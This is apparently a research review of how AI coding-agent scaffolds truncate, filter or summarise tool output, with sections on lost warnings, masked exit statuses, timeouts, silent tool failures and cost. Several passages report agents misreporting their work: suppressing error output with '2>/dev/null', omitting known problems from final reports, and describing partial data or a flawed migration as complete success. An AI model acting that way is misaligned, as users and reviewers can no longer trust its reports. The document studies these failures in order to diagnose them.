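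2. If an output contains an explicit error, such as a syntax error or an exception trace, TACO leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it applies the matching rules.
3. If a long output matches no rule, the model reads the first 2,000 and last 500 characters and writes a new rule for that kind of command.
4. If the agent requests the full output or repeats the command, TACO treats this as a complaint. It suspends the rule, and the model writes a more cautious replacement.
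5. After the task, TACO returns the rules that worked to the pool. It ranks each by *c* × (*n* + 1), where *c* is a confidence score between 0 and 1 and *n* is the number of successful uses.

TACO learns only from complaints, not from whether the agent solved the task. This keeps the benchmark's answers out of the rules, but an unnoticed loss then counts in a rule's favour. If a rule removes a warning and the agent carries on without it, there is no complaint, so *n* goes up and the rule rises in the ranking.

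The rules can also depend heavily on a guess about the task. In one task, the agent had to find a secret hidden in a program, and the model wrote a rule that kept only errors and lines in the secret's expected format from the program's output. The agent solved the task, but the rule would have removed the secret if it had been in another format.

#### Did the critical text survive?

To check the quality of the compression, Ren and colleagues randomly sampled 200 outputs that TACO had shortened. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.5 the task, the command, and the original and shortened versions of each output. By the judge's ratings, TACO preserved the critical information in 96.0% of cases, removed noise in 81.0%, and kept enough other useful context in 78.5%.

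The first figure, 96.0%, somewhat overstates how well the system preserves critical information, because the judge was instructed to count that information as preserved even if the original output contained none. The third figure deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because by the judge's definition, compression in the other 43 cases was so harsh that the agent would probably have to run commands again.

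The judge flagged eight outputs for a possible critical loss, and the researchers inspected them all. In five, TACO had removed the confirmation at the end of an installation log. Two were long files that it had shortened, and one was text that the agent had just written. Only one of the shortened files led to a complaint, and the researchers saw no effect on the agent's behaviour in the other seven cases.

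An example elsewhere in the paper shows why a missing confirmation can matter. TACO reduced the output of a package installation from 10,071 characters to 73. The original, as printed, ends with the installer setting up the requested package, `r-base`, and doing its final processing. The shortened version begins with "[WAITING]" and gives the current status as "Setting up x11-utils", a different package. The researchers argue that the agent needs to know only whether the installation has finished, but the shortened text suggests that it has not.

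#### Results on benchmarks

Ren and colleagues ran the MiniMax-M2.5 model on six benchmarks with and without TACO. Total tokens, which include those spent on writing rules, fell by 12% to 27% with TACO on five benchmarks and by only 2.7% on the sixth, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0. The success rate stayed the same on one benchmark and rose by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points on the others.

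Many of TACO's gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the success rate rose from 42.8% to 44.2%, while the standard deviation without TACO was 2.5 points. All six models tested improved on both versions of Terminal-Bench, which is better evidence than the size of the gains.

It is less certain that the rules would work as well on new tasks, because they were tested on the same benchmark that TACO used to refine them. TACO went through that benchmark several times until its highest-ranked rules stopped changing. One rule that the paper presents as a good example applies only to commands that name the file `secrets.7z`.

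### Summarization by a language model

The scaffold summarizes output by sending it to a language model, usually with the command and the task. This method doesn't require knowing the output's format in advance. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, chose this method because every project formats its test logs differently, which makes a complete set of rules hard to write.

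They first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old results. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ignored it and went on with the task, even when the instructions told them to do nothing but erase. The researchers therefore gave the job to a separate, cheaper model, GPT-5 mini. Their system, AgentDiet, runs after each step of the agent, a step being a tool call and its result:

```
after step s:
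    old = step s - 2
    if length(old) <= 500 tokens: stop
    shorter = model(instructions, steps s - 3 to s)
    if length(old) - length(shorter) > 500 tokens:
        replace `old` with `shorter` in the conversation
```

So the agent's model receives every result in full for two calls before the short version replaces it. The delay also helps the summarizing model identify what the agent still needs, because its input includes what the agent did next.

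The four parts of the instructions describe the job, define the format of the input and reply, give examples of useless, redundant and outdated text, and set guidelines against losing information. One guideline is to leave a short note in place of whatever the model removes. The researchers revised these guidelines whenever the model deleted too much or too little in their test cases.

In one paper's main example, an agent runs a test suite and one test fails. The step takes up 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 are a list of individual tests. GPT-5 mini keeps the failing test and replaces the list with "individual test lines omitted; mostly PASSED", which reduces the step to 259 tokens.

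That is probably all the agent needs to fix the failure. But "mostly" is a vague description of the test run, because the tests that did not pass might include only the one failure below the note, or also some that the test program skipped. A rule that counted the results would have given exact numbers.

Xiao and colleagues tested AgentDiet with two models on 200 Python tasks and 300 tasks in other languages. It reduced input tokens by 39.9% to 59.7% and total cost by 21.1% to 35.9%, including the cost of GPT-5 mini. The share of tasks solved changed by between −1 and +2 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDiet also prevented many failures in which a very long conversation led the model to repeat invalid tool calls. The number of tasks that reached the 100-step limit fell from 66 to 26.

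These success rates show that the agent could work with the summaries, but they don't measure how accurate the summaries were. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, the agent solved 65 when GPT-5 mini did the shortening and 65 with no shortening. Much cruder methods were also tested. The agent solved 64 tasks when a program randomly deleted 75% of the tokens in long, older steps, and 58 when it deleted those steps entirely. Random deletion increased the average number of steps from 40 to 45, presumably because the agent had to recover some of the missing information.

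Ren and colleagues obtained a worse result for summarization when they compared several methods on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the agent's model:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 23.9% | none |
| 200 fixed rules, drafted by a model and reviewed by people | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Fixed rules that a model wrote for each task | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| Summarization by a model | 20.3% | 21.3% |
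| TACO | 25.9% | 10.8% |

Summarization saved the most tokens, but the agent's solve rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than with no compression. The standard deviation between runs was about 3 points in both conditions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. AgentDiet may have done better because it waits until the agent has had two chances to use the original output, whereas Ren and colleagues appear to have summarized each output before the agent saw it.

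The summarizing model's instructions allowed it to remove text only if the agent would still make exactly the same correct decision, and required it to keep every error, file path, version number and test count. To follow the first instruction, the model had to predict what the agent would do with text that the agent had not yet read.

The instructions also required a status of "success", "failed" or "running" for every output. Many commands print nothing that shows which status applies, and the model's input did not include the exit status. The model then has to guess, and the agent receives the guess in the same form as a status that the output supports. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues measured how often a summary contained a false statement.

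When OpenDev used a model to summarize its whole conversation history, Bui found that the summaries lost file paths and variable names. As a result, the agent referred to files that did not exist and got function names wrong.

Bui also found that errors accumulate when a model summarizes an earlier summary. OpenDev now writes a fresh summary from the full history after every five new messages and gives the model the most recent exchanges word for word. It can do this only because it keeps the full history after the model stops receiving it.

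## Which errors and warnings disappear, and why?

In an invented example, an agent runs a migration, here a script that copies 50,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. The script prints 2,000 lines of 60 characters each, 120,000 characters in total. Nearly all of them report progress, but line 1,400 is a warning:

```
line 1       Copied batch 1
...
line 1,400   WARNING: 312 rows skipped, invalid date
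...
line 2,000   Done
```

The script's author decided that a few bad records shouldn't hold up the rest, so the script continues after the warning and exits with status zero.

The table shows what remains after four kinds of shortening, first with the warning at line 1,400 and then at line 1,990.

| What the model gets | Lines that remain | Warning at line 1,400 | Warning at line 1,990 | "Done" |
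|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30,000 characters | 1 to 500 | lost | lost | lost |
| Last 5,000 characters | about 83, from 1,918 on | lost | kept | kept |
| First and last 128 lines | 1 to 128 and 1,873 to 2,000 | lost | kept | kept |
| Lines containing "error" | none | lost | lost | lost |

When the warning is at line 1,400, the two methods that keep the end of the output are the most misleading, because the model receives "Done" and an exit status of zero, which look like complete success. The prefix cut also loses the warning, but it loses "Done" too, so the model has a reason to check how the script ended. The filter returns nothing, which is easy to mistake for proof that nothing went wrong.

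When the same warning is at line 1,990 instead, two of the four methods keep it. The filter drops it at both positions because of its wording, and would have kept it at both if it had been labeled "ERROR" instead of "WARNING".

Whether a message survives depends on its position or wording, not its importance. A warning about 30,000 skipped rows would be no more likely to survive than a similarly worded warning about 3 in the same position. A truncation marker helps only a little, because after the third method it could show that 1,744 lines are missing but not that one of them is a warning.

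### Where errors appear in build logs

How often these rules lose something important depends on where programs report problems and how they word them. Most of the evidence comes from continuous integration (CI), in which a service automatically builds and tests a project whenever someone changes it, and saves the output.

*A Two-Staged LLM-Based Framework for CI/CD Failure Detection and Remediation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes LogSage, a system that diagnoses failed CI runs at ByteDance. LogSage prioritizes the end of the log because, in its developers' experience, most critical errors appear there. A failure often ends the run abruptly, so little follows it. The paper gives no figures for this.

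*LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) provides indirect figures. It contains 35 real failures from GitHub's CI service, with a median log length of about 5,000 lines. Oin shortened each log in several ways and had three language models diagnose the failure from the shortened versions. Diagnoses scored higher for identifying the right kind of failure, the relevant files and the decisive evidence, and lower for making false claims.

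| What the models received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole log | 0.353 |
| Last 200 lines | 0.614 |
| Lines matching failure patterns, with some context | 0.639 |
| Matching lines, or the last 200 lines if the matches exceed 120,000 tokens | 0.666 |

The last two hundred lines make up only 4% of a log of median length, so they must usually have contained much of the evidence. Giving models the whole log worked badly partly because the longest logs didn't fit in their context windows. The averages in the bottom three rows are too close to rank with confidence, since Oin expects that more cases could shift them by 0.05.

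However, these runs all failed, and an error that stops a program appears near the end of its output. The migration continues after the warning and prints another 600 lines, so a tail-only cut drops the warning. Keeping only the end is therefore reasonable for fatal errors but works poorly for problems that a program works around.

*LogChunks* (Brandt, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) is a more direct source. It contains 797 logs of failed builds from 80 projects in 29 programming languages. Brandt copied out the first passage in each log that explained the failure. The paper doesn't report where in the logs these passages appear, but anyone could calculate this from the dataset.

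The paper shows how much the wording of failure messages varies. In one failed build of the PHP programming language, the passage includes "ERROR: process timed out". In another build of the same project it is "Illegal switch 'j' specified!", which a filter that keeps only lines containing "error" would remove. The search terms Brandt noted for other logs include "=DIFF=" and "ERR!", which don't contain the word "error" either. Sometimes the log records only that a command exited with 1, and the reason is in a separate file.

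Brandt and colleagues also asked the developers who had caused the failures whether the passages were right. The developers answered about 144 logs, and 12 passages were wrong. One of the 12 contained only a warning, and the developer wanted to add the line stating that the project treats warnings as errors. Others contained an error that the build had later ignored. A filter that keeps errors and drops warnings can therefore remove the message that explains a failure and keep one that is harmless.

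LogSage catches more by searching for a longer list of 14 terms, including "fatal", "cannot", "missing" and "no such file", but none of them appears in the migration's warning. LogSage also compares the failed log with the last three successful runs of the same job and keeps any kind of line that those runs don't contain. That could catch an unusual warning whatever its wording, but it requires earlier runs, and a migration may run only once.

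Long word lists also match too much. In one of Oin's cases, a log from the Rust compiler's tests, words such as "error" and "failed" appeared throughout the ordinary progress messages. After filtering, this 31,000-line log still took up 161,000 tokens, and a 10,000-line Node.js log took up 359,000. Two of the three models gave no diagnosis for either log. A scaffold that applied its usual size limit to these results would again keep or drop text according to its position.

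A filter may find the right line but drop the lines that explain it. With its standard settings, RTK's error-extraction mode scored only 0.470 in Oin's benchmark. It removed expected-versus-actual comparisons and parts of compiler errors, which the models needed for the diagnosis. Another RTK mode reduced logs to an average of 810 tokens, and with it the models gave a confident but wrong diagnosis in 13% of cases.

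People who judge relevance by reading the log keep far more of it than any of these methods do. In Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), *LogSieve*, two researchers labelled all 14,646 lines from 20 failed runs of Android projects, marking a line as relevant if it helped explain the failure. On average, their labels allowed 42% of lines to be removed, whereas keeping 200 lines out of 5,000 removes 96%. Even with only the lines labelled irrelevant removed, GPT-4o gave exactly the same category of failure as it did with the full log in only 80% of cases, although some of the differences may be just in wording.

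Barnes and colleagues were studying failures, so they excluded the 7,045 successful runs from the 9,166 they had collected. The benchmarks by Oin and by Brandt and colleagues also contain only failures. None of this work can show where warnings appear in the output of successful commands, when the exit status gives the agent no reason to look for them.

In *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data*, Gallaba, Macho and colleagues (2018) studied 3.7 million CI jobs from 1,276 open-source projects and found that 12% of passing builds contained a failure that the developers had chosen to ignore. Ignoring the failure may have been sensible in most cases, but an agent that sees only "passed" can't tell whether it was.

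### How one cut removed the same data almost every time

When a program always prints its data in the same order, a positional cut always removes the same part. This happened in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), a study in which an agent looks for the cause of faults that the researchers deliberately introduced into a running system. The agent's evidence is a kernel trace, a detailed recording of what the processes on a Linux machine did.

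The scaffold kept the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. In 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and every shortened result was invalid JSON. The model had room for more text, since the largest prompt in any run had 23,000 tokens, less than 6% of its 400,000-token window.

One of the tools returned a JSON document with two lists of containers, the isolated environments in which services run. The lists always appeared in the same order. The scaffold truncated the results of 742 calls, and the first list reached the model in 99.3% of them and the second in 4.7%.

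A faulty process that started during the recording appeared in the first list, but one that was already running appeared only in the second, so the agent needed different lists for the two kinds of fault. It identified the faulty process in 40 to 55 of 60 runs for the first kind, depending on the application, but in only 0 to 24 of 60 for the second. The researchers had assumed that kernel traces contained too little evidence about processes that were already running.

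#### Replaying the results

The transcripts contained both the full results and the text sent to the model, so Sehgal and colleagues could replay 864 results from 31 runs with different truncation methods. The original method turned every result over the limit into invalid JSON, while a method that removed whole records produced no invalid JSON.

The cut mainly affected tools that return lists. It broke half of the process listings and 43% of the outputs from the agent's own analyses, but only 1% of short summaries. The paper reports that 2.5% of all calls were affected, far below the 34% in the 720 runs, and doesn't explain the difference. A low overall share would make the fault hard to notice, because someone who checks a few calls at random will probably see complete results.

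They also replayed a recording from a real deployment with 21 containers, where a limit on processor time slowed one service. The listing had 33,370 characters, more than five times the character limit. Truncation kept 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which was the one with evidence about the slow service.

#### Other frameworks

Sehgal and colleagues then read the code of seven software packages for building agents, in current versions:

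- Two cut by position without regard to structure. LangChain's core package keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents removes the middle of anything longer than 20,000 characters.
- Three don't cut tool output, so long results can fill the context window instead.
- One cuts only the data that it records for tracing.
- One has a component for shell commands that removes whole lines and marks the cut.

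This shows that the fault is possible elsewhere, but not how often it occurs. The researchers measured lost data only in their own scaffold.

#### The experiment and its refuted prediction

The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of fault matches the difference in delivery, but that doesn't prove the cut caused it. When the researchers repaired the cut, they also gave the agent two new analysis tools, which could have improved its answers on their own. They therefore put the old faults back one at a time, keeping the agent, model, tools and task the same, and wrote down their predictions before each round.

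The main comparison used five recordings in which the faulty process started during the recording. The agent analysed each one three times per configuration, except in the last row, which has ten runs. The table gives the median per run, except for correct answers. A computation is an analysis the agent runs on the trace, and a finding is a result it records for its verdict.

| Configuration | Correct answers | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation |
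|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Prefix cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Prefix cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields in reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

The important test was the third row, where the fields were reversed, so the list that named the culprit came last and the cut removed it from every listing. The agent still named the culprit in all 15 runs, although Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall.

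The agent found the name elsewhere. The faulty process was the busiest on the machine, with 14% of all kernel events, so it came near the top of every table that the agent sorted by activity, and truncation kept the top rows. Compared with the repaired version, the agent made 43% more tool calls and ran twice as many computations, but it still recorded 11 findings. The last row shows that the reversed order alone didn't cause the extra work.

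The researchers concluded that cutting tool output leads to wrong answers only if the agent has no other way to find the evidence. This is plausible, but they came up with it after their prediction had failed, and the experiment didn't test it. A test would need a culprit that is hard to find without the missing list.

#### Why the effect on accuracy is still unproven

They tried to run such a test, but three early attempts failed because even the repaired agent couldn't find the cause, so the cut couldn't make its performance worse. They then gave the agent more steps and returned to the recording from the real deployment, where the slow service was one of five similar containers and caused only about 1.4% of kernel events. The agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and in 0 of 5 runs with the cut.

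Even if the cut made no difference, all three correct answers would fall among the six repaired runs about one time in eight. All eleven runs also used the same recording, and the repaired agent's three wrong answers had nothing to do with missing data. Sehgal and colleagues therefore describe whether the cut caused wrong answers as an open question. Their evidence that it did is weak, though they have strong evidence that the cut systematically destroyed data and made the agent work harder.

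The migration's warning resembles the quiet culprit because it appears in a single line. The agent could also check the migration by counting the records in both tables. But the agent in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment knew it was looking for a fault, whereas an agent that has just read "Done" has little reason to look for one.

### How a pipe hides a failing exit status

An exit status takes up almost no space and survives any cut the scaffold makes. The model can still lose it by running a command such as `pytest | tail -n 20`, because bash reports the exit status of `tail` instead of `pytest`. The scaffold then treats a failed test run as successful. If the scaffold saves long output in a spill file, the file contains only the 20 lines that `tail` printed.

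*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when a test command has stopped working. Many projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file, typically named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, this file told agents to run `pytest tests/ifds`. The developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026 without correcting the instruction, so the command found no tests and exited with an error.

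The researchers introduced eight small bugs into pyflow and asked Claude Code to fix each one five times with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five times with Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 80 runs. In 78 runs, the agent used the outdated path. Every agent that ran the command piped the output through `tail` or `head`. In 64 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't mark any of these calls as an error.

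In all 40 runs with Sonnet, the first such call printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Sonnet could read this message, but the call counted as a success. In 16 of its 38 affected runs, Haiku also removed the message by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards everything a program writes to standard error.

In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. This never happened in 40 runs with a corrected instruction. An agent that stopped after that check would have delivered an untested fix, even though its history contained a successful test command.

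These agents kept going and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, though Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls, compared with 5.8 when the instruction was correct. The bugs were small and the missing folder was easy to notice, so the study is better evidence of how easily the false success arises than of the harm it could cause on harder tasks.

The shell option `pipefail` makes a pipeline fail if any program in it fails. It restores the exit status but not the text that `tail` or `2>/dev/null` removed.

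### Output that arrives after a timeout

A time limit also cuts off any output the command would have printed after the limit expires. Suppose the migration takes ten minutes, prints at a steady rate and has a two-minute limit. The scaffold can return at most the first 400 lines, and the warning would appear five minutes later.

If the scaffold kills the script, the new table contains about a fifth of the records, but if the script keeps running unnoticed, the table will eventually contain nearly all of them. The model may receive the same 400 lines and the same timeout message in both cases. If it then runs the script again, it could copy some records twice.

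Joshi's command with the three-second limit is an example of the second case. The scaffold, which was in a mode that handles a single request unattended, reported that the command had timed out. But the command kept running and made the lasting change it was supposed to make, and the agent's turn ended only after 45 seconds.

That was a single run, but a related fault occurred in all three attempts to reproduce it. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The scaffold immediately recorded that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command then ran to its end and made its change. This can happen when a scaffold stops waiting for a program without stopping the program. In 15 of 88 runs in this mode, processes started by the agent's tools were still running one second after the scaffold exited.

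Joshi reports these results for only one private scaffold, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do show that a scaffold can tell a model that a change failed when it actually took place, the opposite of the error in the migration. But when Joshi killed the whole scaffold in the middle of a command and restarted it, the scaffold correctly told the model in all three runs that the outcome was unknown and that it should check.

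### Results that were incomplete before the scaffold received them

In the cases so far, the tool produced the important text, and something removed it before it reached the model. A tool can also omit data itself and still report success.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. Most of these tools query a public database through two layers, and either layer can drop information. The database's API (application programming interface) lets other programs request data, and a wrapper turns the API into a tool that an agent can call.

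Singh and colleagues define a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, with nothing that adequately discloses this to the agent or user. This excludes timeout messages but includes an API call that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, if the agent then presents them as "the records".

Researchers had a language model compare the documentation of each database, API and wrapper, and propose places where information might get lost. An agent then ran queries aimed at those places. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases for 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 of these to an API and 25 to a wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 cases), followed by differences in searching, filtering or ranking (20 cases).

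Some cases closely resemble truncation. A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, drops the fields in the API's response that show how complete and how contaminated a genome sequence is, so an agent can use a poor sequence without any sign of its quality.

In other cases, an empty result is ambiguous. When a clinical trial has no published results, the ClinicalTrials.gov tool reports success and returns an empty list of outcomes, while the website shows "No Results Posted". The agent can't tell from the empty list whether the trial has no published results or the tool failed to fetch them.

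The 91 failures are 46% of the test cases, but this rate can't be generalized to scientific tools because the researchers chose databases with documented problems and aimed their queries at suspected weak points. The agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and a stronger one might have detected more of the gaps.

Unlike truncation by a scaffold, these omissions usually leave no marker, and storing the full tool result doesn't recover the missing data. If a search returns 1,000 of 61,000 entries, even a complete log at the scaffold or gateway will contain only those 1,000.

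### From a partial failure to a reported success

The last step at which warnings can disappear is the agent's own report. Singh and colleagues noticed that their agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login or an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete. They call this effect "silent amplification", in which a limitation that did little harm in the tool's output becomes a false statement once the agent treats partial data as complete.

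Errors and warnings can also disappear when an agent divides its work among several workers. In a separate set of runs with 554 workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that 98 passed nothing to the part of the agent that wrote the verdict. Sending nothing looked exactly like reporting that there was no problem.

A model may also see a warning but not pass it on to the user. In the study of outdated instructions, Sonnet's final report mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report named the faulty function. In those runs, the agent usually found the folder missing while checking its fix. When the bug report was vague, the agent ran the outdated command earlier, to reproduce the bug, and its final report didn't mention the folder in any of 20 runs. Haiku mentioned it in 3 of 38 runs.

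Each step in the migration is reasonable given the one before. The script skips 312 records with invalid dates and continues, as its author intended. Because it reaches the end, it prints "Done" and exits with code zero. The scaffold keeps the last 5,000 characters, which contain no sign of a problem. The agent then reports that it has moved all 50,000 customers, although the new table contains 49,688.

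The user may then ask the agent to delete the old table, which now holds the only records of the other 312 customers. If the log contains only the text the model received, a reviewer will find that it matches the agent's report.

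## How much does shortening tool output save over a whole task?

Removing 60% of a test log cuts the cost of the whole task by less than 60%. The log is only part of what the model reads, and providers charge much less for text they have already processed. If the agent needs something from the removed part, it has to make extra calls, which add to the cost.

### What one result costs

*TurnCost* models the cost of a run in turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the tool result that follows. Let *o* be the number of tokens the model writes in a turn and *r* the number in the tool result. The scaffold only ever adds to the conversation, so the input for turn *t* is the starting prompt plus everything since:

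```
C(t) = C(0) + [o(1) + r(1)] + ... + [o(t-1) + r(t-1)]
```

With prompt caching, the provider charges the full input price only for the newest result and a lower price for the rest. After the first turn, the cost is:

```
cost of turn t = cached price × [C(t) - r(t-1)]
               + input price  × r(t-1)
               + output price × o(t)
```

The user therefore pays the full price for each result once and the cached price on every later turn.

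The paper's example prices are $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens. In the earlier example with 50 calls, the scaffold sends 2.45 million tokens of tool output, but only 98,000 of them are new. Without caching, all 2.45 million would cost $7.35. With caching, the new tokens cost $0.29 and the repeated ones $0.71, for a total of $1.00. Ignoring caching would therefore overstate the savings from shorter output by a factor of about seven.

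Real runs give a similar ratio. In the 600 runs that *TurnCost* examined, 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache under nearly ideal conditions. Ignoring the discount on cached tokens would then overstate the cost by a factor of 7.1 on average. That factor falls to 4.0 if caching is 90% as effective, and to 1.45 if it is 50% as effective.

### When a summary by a cheaper model pays for itself

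Suppose a cheaper model summarizes a result after turn *j* of a run with *T* turns, reducing it from *r* tokens to *s*. The main model then reads *r* − *s* fewer tokens on each remaining turn. The summary saves money if:

```
(r - s) × cached price × (T - j)
    > cheap model's input price  × (r + instructions)
    + cheap model's output price × s
```

When the summary and the instructions are very short compared with the result, this simplifies to:

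```
T - j > cheap model's input price / cached price
```

In the paper's example, the cheaper model charges $0.15 per million input tokens. Dividing that by the main model's cached price of $0.30 gives a break-even point of 0.5 turns, so the summary pays for itself even if only one turn remains. The comparison has to use the cached price, not the $3.00 list price. At $0.60, a model would cost a fifth of the list price but twice the cached price, so its summaries would save money only if more than two turns remained.

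The simplified rule doesn't work for short results. Suppose the result has 200 tokens, the instructions 500, and the summary 10, and the cheaper model charges $0.60 per million output tokens. The summary then takes two turns to pay for itself, and after 50 turns it has saved about a quarter of a cent.

The full formula slightly understates the saving, because it counts the main model's first reading of the result at the cached price.

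### How large results are in practice

The 600 runs came from a public collection and covered two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands (another open-source coding agent), each with two open-weight models. Across the four combinations, the median tool result had 118 to 286 tokens, and the 90th percentile was about 750 to 1,260. The large build logs that people usually cite to justify compression were near the 99th percentile.

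More than half of the tool output came from edits, because the editing tools return the changed part of the file. These results averaged 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands. Edit results are also risky to shorten, since they contain the code the agent is working on.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured similar sizes in newer scaffolds. They ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash on 45 difficult repair tasks in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

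| Scaffold | Median result | Mean result | 90th percentile | Fixed text in every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 392 characters | 1,237 characters | 3,095 characters | 16,600 tokens |
| mini-SWE-agent | 461 characters | 1,186 characters | 3,121 characters | 800 tokens |
| OpenCode | 311 characters | 1,103 characters | 3,049 characters | 7,000 tokens |

*TurnCost* attributes small tool results to SWE-agent's concise tools, but mini-SWE-agent, which has only a plain shell, has a median result of about 210 tokens, within *TurnCost*'s range. That figure uses Liu and Han's estimate of 2.2 characters per token for mini-SWE-agent. Purpose-built tools may help keep results short, but models also seem to choose commands that print little.

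Nine in ten tool results in Claude Code were about 3,000 characters or shorter, so changing its 30,000-character limit would affect few of them. The fixed system prompt and tool definitions made up 22% of the average input per call.

### Fewer turns or shorter results?

In *TurnCost*, the number of turns alone explains 84% of the variation in a run's cost (on a logarithmic scale), while average result size alone explains 4%. Doubling the number of turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3. *TurnCost* concludes that cutting unnecessary turns is more promising than shortening long results.

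The 4% for result size on its own understates its effect, because long runs tended to have smaller results. Adding result size to the number of turns raises the explained variation from 84% to 94.5%, which is about two-thirds of what was left to explain. The paper acknowledges that the link between turns and cost is partly automatic, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Nobody has yet shown that agents could skip those turns and still solve the tasks.

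Tool output can account for much of each run's cost even if it explains little of the difference in cost between runs. *TurnCost* reports that shrinking every tool result to 5% of its size would save 48% to 60% of the cost, assuming the shrinking itself were free and did not affect the agent.

The methods the paper simulated saved much less than the theoretical maximum. Summaries by a cheaper model and plain truncation both saved 11% to 19% when applied to every result above 200 tokens, and almost nothing when applied only to results above 5,000. Their savings never differed by more than 0.17 percentage points, so summarizing is worthwhile only if it preserves information better. The paper doesn't fully explain why truncation saves so much less than the maximum when results above 200 tokens must contain most of the text.

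These savings are calculated from finished runs, so the agent couldn't react to the missing text, and nobody checked whether the summaries would have been good. The collection also excludes runs that reached their turn limit or that the scaffold stopped early. A run in which the agent kept rereading a huge log until it ran out of turns would be missing, so very large results may be more common than the figures suggest.

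The runs do show how agents reacted to truncation that really happened. The 518 truncation markers were spread over 367 runs:

| Marker | Cases | Next action was a narrower request |
|---|---|---|
| With advice, such as using `grep -n` | 468 | 76.9% |
| Without advice | 50 | 44.0% |

No agent repeated the identical command, and only one ended its run immediately after a marker with advice. The advice probably helps, and it adds only a few tokens. But it wasn't randomly assigned, so differences between scaffolds or commands could explain part of the gap. The paper also didn't check whether the narrower requests found the missing text.

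### When fewer tokens cost more

In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) measured cost from actual bills, which include whatever the agent does in response to shorter output. They ran Claude Code with three Claude models on 103 tasks and compared four setups: no compression, RTK, RTK-ML (an experimental extension of RTK that groups and ranks search results), and Headroom (a proxy that rewrites requests on their way to the provider). Every task ran in all four setups from identical copies, in random order, for 2,908 runs in total.

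| Setup | Success rate | Average turns | Change in cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 96.2% | 4.46 | |
| RTK | 96.4% | 4.32 | −2.7% (−5.6 to −0.1) |
| RTK-ML | 97.5% | 4.69 | +6.8% (+2.8 to +11.3) |
| Headroom | 97.8% | 4.20 | +48.4% (+42.3 to +55.0) |

RTK-ML removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, but the tasks cost more overall. Tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the bill, so this cut could save at most about 1.3%. The agent spent less while searching for code, but it made its first edit later and went back to searching more often afterwards. The later stages added about four times what the search stage had saved. GitHub's early tests with Copilot showed the same pattern.

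The other two setups provide little evidence about compression. RTK removed only 1.3% of the tool output in these tasks, which is too little to explain even a 2.7% saving. Headroom recorded no compressed tokens, so compression can't explain its higher cost. In a smaller test with Codex, runs with Headroom cost 12% less but took more than three times as long.

The 3.3% share shouldn't be applied to long tasks. With fewer than five turns per run, Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions made up about 75% of the cost. Weinberger and Hozez separately analysed 41 interactive sessions with developers, where this fixed text was only about 8% of the input. The parts that a compression tool can change, which include tool output, rose from 6% to about 30% of the estimated cost. They estimate that compression could save up to 9% in these sessions, if it removed the same share of the text and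 the agent didn't compensate with extra work. In *TurnCost*'s runs, which typically had 60 to 134 turns, tool results made up 66% to 74% of the conversation's growth.

### Compressed output as input for another program

An earlier version of RTK-ML also produced wrong answers. To count search matches per file, agents ran commands like this:

```
grep ... | cut -d: -f1 | sort | uniq -c
```

`grep` normally prints the file name, a colon, the line number and the matching text. `cut` keeps the text before the first colon, and the last two programs count the repeats. But when `grep` ran through RTK-ML, it printed a ranked summary in a different format. The other programs processed the summary without an error and returned entries such as `src/8` instead of file names.

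This caused all four of RTK-ML's genuine failures in that round of tests. RTK-ML reduced tool-output tokens by 40.3%, but its success rate was 93.3%, compared with 100% for the other setups.

Here the compression ran inside the pipeline and made it return wrong counts, so even a complete log of the shell's output would contain only those counts. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to know that a filter had run.

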